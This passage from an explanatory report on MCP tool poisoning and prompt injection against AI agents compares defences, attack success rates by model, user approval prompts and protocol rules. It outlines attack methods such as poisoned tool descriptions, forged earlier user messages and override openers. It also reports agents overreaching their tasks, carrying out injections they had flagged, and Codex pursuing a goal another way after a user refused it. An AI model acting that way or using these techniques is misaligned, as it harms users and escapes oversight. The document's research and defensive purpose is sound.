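| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 80.0% | 52.0 | 7.3 |

With no one to ask, PRUDENTIA completed 30 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent when both used GPT-4o, but about the same number when both used GPT-5. The extra planning steps probably help GPT-5 with the tasks themselves, so comparing PRUDENTIA with and without someone to ask is a fairer measure of how much the restrictions reduce task completion. That difference is about 7 points. All four models are old, and newer ones may lose less.

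With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the task type, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for an agent that only labels data and checks calls. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce this cost.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a second estimate from AgentDojo, for a different system that limits the authority agents pass on. With simulated human approval, the system's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. The paper attributes four failures involving a file-deletion tool to the policy, which didn't list reading and then deleting as a risky combination. Like recognising bad text in validation, writing good rules for confinement depends on people.

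### The descriptions are still trusted

PRUDENTIA wouldn't have stopped the poisoned calculator. Like FIDES, it treats tool descriptions as trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues put tool poisoning outside its scope. The instructions in the calculator's description would be part of a trusted context, so the call that passes on the user's files would satisfy the trusted-action rule. The call would fail the permitted-flow rule because of its recipient, but PRUDENTIA allows a call that satisfies either rule.

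A host could change this by requiring every call to an outside server to satisfy the permitted-flow rule. It could also label tool descriptions as untrusted, but it couldn't hide them in variables, because the model needs to read them to choose a tool. The context would then be untrusted from the first line, and the host would ask the user to approve almost every consequential action.

Hosts can use validation for tool descriptions, where confinement is weak, and confinement for results, which can't be approved in advance. A person or a registry can review a description once, and the host can pin it and treat it as trusted until it changes. The host can hide results in variables. A host that used only one method would leave either the descriptions or the results unprotected.

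### Tools that have to give guidance

Some tools exist to guide what an agent does next. A documentation service, for example, is useless if the agent can't act on the documentation. The objection is that if untrusted text may never determine an action, confinement protects the user by making such tools useless.

The objection doesn't apply to every task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. If *S*(*d*) is the set of sequences that work for data *d*, the condition is that

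⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*.

Forwarding a weather report to a colleague meets this condition, because the agent makes the same calls whatever the report contains. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" doesn't, because the calls depend on which tasks are on the list.

Even when the text matters, it often needs to answer only a narrow question. A host can restrict the second model to a fixed set of replies, such as "rain" or "no rain", and use the reply to choose between booking a museum and booking a boat. A dishonest weather server could still cause the wrong choice, but it couldn't make the host book anything else.

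An agent can also read guidance freely if it only has to pass on what it learned. In one AgentDojo run, PRUDENTIA read calendar entries and an email without endorsement, then told the user about their appointments and gave them a password reset link. It made no call with consequences, so it didn't need approval. The labels wouldn't have protected the user from a false link, though, since following it would have been the user's own action.

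When guidance has to lead to real actions, PRUDENTIA relies on the user to endorse it. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. This keeps the tool useful, but the user has to judge the text, and a user who endorses a poisoned guide gives its author the power over the agent that the design was meant to withhold.

For a coding assistant, a host could instead let the agent follow the guide in a closed workspace with no passwords and access only to approved packages, then have the developer review the result. The agent could then follow the guide for much of the work with little at risk until the review. It is unknown how many tasks the agent would fail to complete under these limits. AgentDojo has no programming tasks, so the 7-point loss with GPT-5 is weak evidence about the agents that depend most on other people's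 instructions.

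## The model as judge of what it reads

Once a server's text is in the context, whether the agent tries to act on it depends on the model. A model can interpret prose in any style, and it has the user's request in the same context, so it can work out that adding two numbers doesn't require anyone's login key. But the text it is judging also influences its judgment, so a plausible excuse that has no effect on a scanner's rules may persuade a model.

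### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, uses these levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
| System | Other rules and messages from OpenAI |
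| Developer | Whoever built the application |
| User | The person using it |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that the context can override |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any message |

To decide what to follow, the model is supposed to:

1. Collect the instructions in the Model Spec and in the plain text of system, developer and user messages.
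2. Give each one the level of the section or message it appears in.
3. Drop any that conflict with a higher level or that a later message at the same level replaces.

An instruction in a tool result doesn't count at step 1 unless someone with authority has told the model to follow it. OpenAI trains models on tasks that require them to rank instructions by trust level, and reports that this makes them more robust to prompt injection in tool results. It acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the ranking in the update of 18 August 2026. Anthropic similarly tells Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to treat instructions in documents and tool outputs as information.

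The authority of tool descriptions is less clear. According to the Model Spec, a system or developer message lists the available tools with documentation for each. Under step 2, an instruction in that documentation would have the same authority as the rest of the message. This makes sense if developers write their own tools, but with MCP the documentation may come from a stranger. An instruction that the weather company put in a forecast would have no authority, but the model could reasonably treat the same instruction in the company's tool description as coming from the application's developer.

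A host could present tool descriptions as quoted or untrusted text, which has no authority in any message. The developer would then have to tell the model to rely on the descriptions only for using the tools. This would help against a calculator whose description includes rules about email, but less against the original poisoned calculator, because its instructions explained how to fill in one of its own parameters.

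Ranking also doesn't settle what to do when a user tells the model to follow an outside text. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow security instructions on a company wiki, and an attacker has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The user has authorized the model to follow the page, so the model has to notice that the step makes no sense and ask the user about it. An agent that follows a guide from a documentation service faces the same problem.

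### MCPTox: were abler models easier to fool?

In August 2025, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, published the first large test of tool poisoning. (Zhiqiang Wang also led the work on MindGuard.) They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases. In each case they added a poisoned tool to the system prompt, next to the server's real tools, and gave the model a harmless request. The poisoned descriptions attempted one of three things:

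- A tool with an ordinary function, such as telling the time, told the model to do something harmful with another tool first. This worked 36.7% of the time.
- A tool that looked like a background process set a rule for other tasks, such as reading a key file before any file operation. This worked 26.7% of the time.
- A tool changed the details of a call to another tool, such as the recipient of an email. This worked 46.7% of the time.

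The last kind may work best because the model still calls the tool the user wanted, and only one detail is wrong.

The 20 "agents" in the study were 16 models, four of which the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, meaning that the model works through a problem before it answers. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack takes advantage of their skill at following instructions. Their main evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models:

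| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate by at least 22 percentage points for every model. This is good evidence of reasoning's effect because each comparison uses the same model and the same tests. The evidence about size is much weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model resisted attacks better than the 8-billion one, and the largest model resisted them better than the 32-billion one. Across developers, attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 70.2% against Phi-4, a much smaller model from Microsoft.

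A low rate in this test also didn't mean that a model had recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, refused in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the instruction, and weak models often ignore complicated instructions from users too.

### Results by model in July 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli tested a later set of models in the experiment that compared frameworks. These are the success rates by developer:

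| Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
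| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Newer Claude models did much better than older ones. In the closest comparison, the rate fell from 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Sonnet 5. Mistral's newer large model did worse than both its predecessor and the smaller Ministral 3.

So greater ability alone doesn't make a model more or less safe. It probably helps a model follow any instruction, including a planted one, but training can teach the model which instructions to distrust. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that each provider's investment in such training matters most. That fits the results, but they didn't measure the investment.

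Some models now recognise these attacks much more often. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of its 530 tests (42%), compared with 17 of 530 (3%) for Sonnet 4.5.

In 68 of Claude Fable 5's 540 tests, the provider's content filter appears to have blocked the request before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli left these tests out of the model's attack success rate. Counting all of Fable 5's errors as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, which is too harsh because nothing harmful happened. But the filter isn't part of the model, and a customer who uses the model through a different service might not get the same filter.

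### Why the two studies' rates aren't comparable

The 72.8% in MCPTox and the 0.4% for Fable 5 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved. Wang and colleagues looked at the call a model wrote, whether or not anything would have carried it out. Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack as resisted if the model wrote a harmful call but the framework never sent it. This difference alone would make the rates in MCPTox higher.

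Another difference has the opposite effect. MCPTox counted an attack as a failure if the agent called the poisoned tool, because the attack wasn't stealthy. Shaikh and Montaruli counted a call to one of the malicious server's tools as a success if the call contained the attacker's address. Such calls account for 1,067 of their 2,113 successful attacks.

DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the later study. It seems unlikely that the model became that much safer. Its rate was also the same in all nine of the set-ups that performed similarly overall, which is odd if it was judging each attack on its merits. It may have rarely managed to call any tools in these set-ups, and the study had no attack-free runs that could rule this out.

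Comparisons within a study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies, so the fall from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5 is better evidence of progress than any difference from the 2025 figures.

### Naming the attack and then carrying it out

Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 10 of its 527 tests. In 4 of those 10, it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted. Similarly, the Sonnet model in the Context Hub test sometimes warned the user about the fake package but added it anyway.

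A model can give a warning and still make the tool call because both are text it produces, and an agent's software doesn't normally make one depend on the other. A host could add that link by holding any call that follows a warning until someone has looked at it. This would have stopped all four attacks if the host had recognised the warnings.

A model can also resist an attack without mentioning it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. They gave both models emails containing 4,300 injections written by people, and asked for a summary that flagged anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email the attacker wanted, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, so SecAlign's users would have been less likely to find out about an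 attempted attack.

SecAlign did worse in another test, where the emails contained no obvious injection. Users asked only for a summary, but some emails claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Llama sent a reply to 54.0% of these and SecAlign to 88.2%. The rates for similar emails without the false claim were only slightly lower, at 49.8% and 85.1%. Both models mostly failed to respect the limits of the user's request, and the extra training made this worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed responses to familiar wording without improving the model's judgment.

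### Why agents may always be fooled

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training can't fully solve the problem. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the sender, the receiver, whose information it is, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. They extend this to an agent's actions. The argument has four premises:

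1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its circumstances, such as who asked for it and with whose permission.
2. An agent learns some of these circumstances only from claims that it can't verify before it has to act.
3. An attacker can make the same claims falsely, without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
4. If the agent has exactly the same information in a legitimate case and in an attack, it has to treat them in the same way.

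The agent will therefore carry out some attacks, block some legitimate actions, or both. For example, the description of the software release tool from earlier includes an instruction to report every release to an audit address, and the agent can't find out who owns that address.

The agent has the same information whether the company or an attacker owns the address, so it must send the report with the same probability *p* in both cases. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* when an attacker owns the address, and wrongly blocks the report with probability 1 − *p* when the company does. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

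The mathematics is simple and would apply equally to a human clerk with the same information. Premise 1 is hard to dispute, and premise 4 is close to a matter of logic. The main uncertainty is how often premises 2 and 3 are true together. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't establish that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, but they expect these pairs to become more common as people give agents more autonomy.

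This argument differs from the NCSC's point that instructions and data arrive in a single stream. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, also makes the NCSC's point but calls the two "indistinguishable", which is too strong. The same attacks succeed 0.4% of the time against one model and 49.7% against another, which wouldn't happen if no model could tell instructions from data. The single stream is still a good reason to expect no guarantee that a model will tell them apart. Someone might eventually build a model that receives them separately, but it would still have to decide whether a claim in the data was true.

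### Ways around the argument

The most direct reply is to verify more. If the host has a list of the company's addresses, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, external records and asking the user. They respond that an attacker can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. But a host only has to verify the claims that would justify a harmful action, and it can refuse the action if it can't verify them. This will block some legitimate actions.

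That cost may be acceptable, because the two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Say that a share *q* of the cases that look the same to the agent are attacks, that carrying out an attack costs *A*, and that blocking a legitimate action costs *B*. Acting has an expected cost of *qA* and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*B*, so the agent should block if

*q* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

The theorem rules out a policy with no errors, but a host can still choose which errors to risk. If a leak would be 1,000 times as bad as a missed audit report, the agent should block the report when more than about one such case in 1,000 is an attack.

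Users can also reduce the ambiguity by stating limits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents messages that combined a request the user had authorised with one the user hadn't, such as updating a tracker and confirming a deal with an outside company. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. This only works if users think of the right limits beforehand, and the test had no attacker trying to get around them.

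### What a low rate on known attacks shows about new ones

The low rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's study may partly reflect training on similar attacks. The evidence is also weaker than the number of tests suggests, because Fable 5's 465 verdicts come from the same 45 scenarios in different set-ups. Even if a model had resisted all 45 every time, the usual 95% confidence limit would allow a success rate of up to about 6% for other attacks of the same kind, and attackers can also look for different kinds.

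MCPTox shows how much the form of an attack matters. When Wang and colleagues put attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, they succeeded only 0.1% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. Testing only the first kind would have made the model look safe.

The other result concerns attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that changed the details of a call. Their success rate fell from 47.7% to 6.4% when the researchers put an attention-grabbing label in front of the planted instructions, but it was 53.7% when the opening phrase instead told the model to disregard earlier instructions. The model may have learned to distrust the label without learning to recognise what the attack was meant to do.

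The clearest warning comes from an experiment with an attacker that could adapt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks that didn't involve sending anything. Ordinary emails with false claims of permission got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases. When another copy of the same model wrote the emails and revised them after feedback, in up to three separate series of 15 attempts, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

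The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. In one case, the assistant identified the original email as a prompt injection but accepted the rewritten version as the user's own instruction. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates of 63.3% for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the assistant's system prompt. That prompt told the assistant to act when appropriate without asking the user first, so it couldn't expose a forged message by checking with the user. An unauthorised confirmation email is also less harmful than a stolen password, and a model might be more careful with passwords. But repeated attempts don't explain the whole difference, because the attacker's first email already worked 61.4% of the time.

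Some attacks contain no instruction for a model to recognise. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant false data, which the agent then relies on while doing what the user asked. For example, a false entry in a contact list could cause an agent to send a report to the wrong person. Choi and colleagues found ways to run an attacker's code through Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and to make browser agents click where an attacker wanted. Ranking instructions doesn't help much against these attacks because the agent is still following the user's instruction, but relying on false data to do it.

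A low rate is still valuable because it means attackers can't just copy a published attack, which probably stops many of them. But attackers can reach a lot of agents with little effort. At 0.4%, a poisoned description that models read in 10,000 sessions would succeed about 40 times.

Persistence can help attackers too. According to *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc's guide for developers, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 8% with a single attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts when the model operated a computer with all safeguards on. The rate for coding was 0%, so a result from one kind of work may not apply to another.

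### Relying on something no provider guarantees

Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider offers a service-level agreement (a contractual promise to meet a set standard) for resistance to prompt injection. Such a promise would be hard to write, because the rate of successful attacks depends on which attacks people try. Without one, a company that chooses Fable 5 for its 0.4% rate is relying on a measurement of one version over three days in July 2026.

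The model version may change without the company doing anything. Eight of the 18 model names in the study had no date, so the same name could later refer to an updated model. Results for the newer Claude models suggest that an update might improve resistance to attacks, while Mistral's results suggest that it might reduce it. Developers can choose a dated version where the provider offers one, but they will eventually have to replace it. They should then repeat their tests, ideally with some unpublished attacks.

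Developers and users also change models for reasons unrelated to security, such as price or speed. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, switching from Fable 5 to Nova Pro would have raised the attack success rate more than a hundredfold, and the frameworks would have given no warning.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the user has authorised, even though OpenAI's tests found that its newer model was better at resisting direct prompt injection. The check works the same way whichever model writes the call. It will miss some attacks, so a more resistant model still helps by reducing the number that reach it.

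## What a user's approval establishes

Before a host can check a call against what the user has authorised, it needs to know what that is. Most hosts find out by showing the user a prompt with a button that allows the action. A click shows that somebody allowed something, but the approval is informed only if four conditions hold:

1. The user sees what the model will receive.
2. The user understands its likely effect.
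3. The user can refuse at a tolerable cost.
4. The host asks again when it changes.

Hosts ask for approval of servers, tool definitions and single calls, and these meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Approving a server | Approving a tool definition | Approving a single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees what the model will receive | No, because most of the text comes later | Yes, if the host shows all of it | No, the user sees only the action |
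| Understands the likely effect | Hardly | Partly | Often, if the action is simple |
| Can refuse at a tolerable cost | Loses every tool on the server | Loses one tool | Loses one step, but more prompts follow |
| Gets asked again after a change | Rarely | Yes, if the host pins the definition | Yes, unless the user has saved an approval |

A user who approves a server has seen almost none of its text. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* advises users to review the publisher and the configuration before starting a server. This helps the user check the server's origin and launch command, but not what its tools will return. According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, servers listed in a project's own files can start without a separate prompt once the user trusts the project. Claude Code does ask about such servers and, according to Anthropic's documentation,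 ignores approvals in a downloaded project's settings until the user trusts the folder.

A tool definition could meet all four conditions. It exists before the user decides, the host can display and pin it, and a user who refuses it loses only one tool. Understanding its effect is the hard part, since even researchers have to run tests to learn how a model responds to a description. Some hosts also let users turn off future approval requests. GitLab's coding assistant requires approval of every tool in each session by default, but one setting approves "all current and future tools" from a server.

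### What clients display

In spring 2025, users often couldn't see what they were approving, as the programmer Simon Willison explained in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025). Clients didn't normally show tool descriptions, and those that showed them at first didn't tell users when they later changed. In a demonstration by Invariant Labs, Cursor displayed a call that would send someone's WhatsApp history to a stranger, but the messages were past the right-hand edge of the box and Cursor hid the scrollbar. Willison recommended that clients show users the descriptions and alert them to any change.

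Approval prompts for tool calls have since become more precise. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that in VS Code, the user reviews the tool's name and inputs and can approve a single use or save a broader approval. A saved approval can be limited to one website, one folder or commands that begin in a certain way.

Showing the description may not be enough either. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, found that the approval view can differ from what the model receives.

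VS Code is moving away from showing users the text of web pages before the model reads it. In its older harness (the component that runs the agent), users separately approve contacting a website and adding the page to the model's context, so they can read the page first. Microsoft plans to remove that harness in February 2027. In the Copilot harness that replaces it, approving an address for the built-in web tool also lets the model read whatever comes back. Few users would want to read every page before their agent does, but the change removes one of the few prompts that let them approve the text itself.

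### Approving a call doesn't approve the text behind it

When a user refuses a call prompted by a planted instruction, that call doesn't run, but the instruction stays in the agent's context and may lead to another call. Approving a harmless call also doesn't mean the user has judged its result.

An agent may still pursue the same goal after a user refuses its request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests. One developer had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

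Checking the action is still useful when the action looks wrong. If a request for New York's weather contains a year of travel plans, the user can refuse it without knowing the tool's description.

It's harder for a user to spot a problem when each step looks fine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Following instructions planted in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are what the user would expect, so nothing in the request shows that the agent is about to break the user's rule.

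The researchers asked 80 volunteers to review such requests, 20 with each of four designs. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Harmless requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
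| Also the user's original rule and a log of every step | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the outcome | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Showing more facts appears to have prevented many mistakes. It's less clear that linking the steps helped. The adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

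Even with the best design, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of what they saw was unsafe. Real attacks are much rarer, so users have less reason to stay alert. Carefully reviewing 100 prompts a day, at 33 seconds each, would also take 55 minutes.

### How often people read the prompts

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so practitioners are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

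Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides data on what users do. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews the agent's actions in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, so its choice of evidence should be treated with some caution.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

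In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having people review what it let through would have added little.

The testers had less at stake than most users. They weren't working on their own projects, and they knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

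People who review agent-written code show a similar pattern. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points came to approve more. They also wrote fewer or shorter comments, which suggests that they were checking less and hadn't simply learned that the code was good.

Fatigue also leads people to turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without prompting. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect. Approving a setup script, for example, seems routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The collection includes only reports of trouble, so it can't show how often either practice causes it.

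Product design can make this worse, and attackers could exploit it. In the feature request *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a Cursor user complains of having to choose between approving a tool at every call and approving it permanently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

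### What only the user knows

The best argument for asking users to approve an agent's actions is that they know things nobody else does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user would and wouldn't accept. A more capable model can't recover information that was never in the request. The same planted text may also mislead both the agent and a model that judges its actions.

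The paper also reports that, of 21 commercial systems surveyed in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was working and none relied on a model alone to infer what the user wanted. This result is weaker support for the paper's argument than it seems, since companies may use approval prompts because they're easy to build. Four months after the survey, Anthropic made a model's judgment the default for many of its users.

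The argument about missing information still holds, but a user who has the information may not use it well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task without any planted text to prompt them. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

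Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't mentioned but a traveller might welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate was 32.4%. Seven of the 34 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

In another group, a model handled the routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all 7 overreaching actions, and the participants approved 46.1% of them. The model could recognise that an action went beyond the task, but a person had to decide whether to allow it.

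A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. This group stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action, mainly because they approved more of it when asked. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, though Yan didn't test that.

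People seem to engage more when asked about what they want. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they show that users read plans and have opinions about them.

Prompts are also worth keeping for actions that can't be undone. If an attack has got past the registry, the host and the model, a prompt before the agent deletes a database is the last chance to stop it. Even a user who catches only one such command in six prevents some serious harm, and each prompt takes a few seconds to check. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The researchers suggest that prompts should show whether an action is reversible. A host that asked only about irreversible actions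 would also give users fewer chances to get into the habit of clicking "allow".

### When an administrator approves for everyone

In an organisation, the person who approves a server often isn't the person who uses it. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, only owners or administrators can add a custom MCP server to a company's ChatGPT workspace, and each user must still link their own account. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* makes the organisation responsible for verifying that the server is safe before publishing it.

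An administrator is in a better position than an individual user to approve servers and tool definitions. Someone with the right training can take a week to read every description and test the tools with made-up data. Refusing is also easier because nobody is waiting to finish a task, whereas an individual usually has to decide alone while in the middle of one.

An administrator doesn't know what each employee will ask the agent to do, so approving a server for everyone can't replace approving particular actions. A mistaken approval also affects the whole organisation, and employees may assume that any available tool is safe to use with any data.

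According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators control who can use an app and, separately, when ChatGPT asks before using it. The options range from "Always ask" to "Never ask", including one that has ChatGPT ask only about important actions. For apps that let administrators choose individual actions, approving the access an outside service requests doesn't automatically make its new actions available. This helps when a server adds a tool, but it may not help when the server rewrites an existing tool's description.

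Administrators can also reduce the number of prompts for everyone. Garner Health made Claude Code's auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Based on Anthropic's experiment, that may well be safer than 550 people clicking through prompts, but a weakness in one classifier could affect all of them.

An organisation using VS Code can mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, but Microsoft warns that this doesn't guarantee a person will confirm each call in a Copilot session.

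An organisation can also test whether its employees check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also suggests giving them harmless but clearly wrong proposals, while the software blocks the action whatever they click. A bank whose reviewers approved nearly all of these would know that its agents were in practice working unsupervised.

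## What protocol rules, official guidance and law require of each party

A host's developer can build in approval prompts, pin tool descriptions, or do neither. The MCP specification, government guidance and European product law are all relevant to that choice, but they are mostly advice, and few of their binding rules concern what a tool description means.

### Capital letters and consent

The Model Context Protocol specification follows a convention common in technical standards. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, and "SHOULD" marks one that a developer may skip for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The words have these meanings only in capitals. No authority enforces these requirements. Ignoring a MUST makes a program nonconforming, which may matter to customers or a directory, but doesn't by itself break the law.

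The capitals matter most for consent. In the draft of the July 2026 revision, the specification's opening page lists the principle that hosts must get explicit consent before exposing the user's data to a server or invoking any tool, but every "must" in the list is in lower case. The finished page on Model Context Protocol tools uses the weaker SHOULD, in capitals, for its requirements that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation. A host that runs some tools without asking can therefore still conform if it has a good reason.

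The principles also leave open whether a user can consent to many calls at once. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether each call runs, so choosing that mode may not count as explicit consent to any particular call.

The opening page also states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The same would be true of almost any message format. A client can send an identical `tools/call` request whether or not the user approved it, and the server can't tell which happened. The specification could still require clients to compare each new tool definition with the approved one, as ETDI would, but it doesn't.

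### Which text a client has to distrust

Under the specification, clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. A post by the maintainers on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes annotations as a display title and four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so a tool with no annotations counts as one that can change and destroy things.

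A client that distrusts a hint can therefore simply ignore it and assume the worst. It can't do the same with free-text descriptions, because ignoring every untrusted one would leave it with no usable tools from new servers. The opening page does extend the warning to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", which presumably includes free text. But it uses a lower-case "should" and doesn't explain what to do with text that the client distrusts and the model has to read.

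Neither page defines a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that implementations SHOULD NOT rely on a server's self-reported name and version for security decisions, since these are unverified. Each host therefore has to draw up its own list of trusted servers or leave that to the user.

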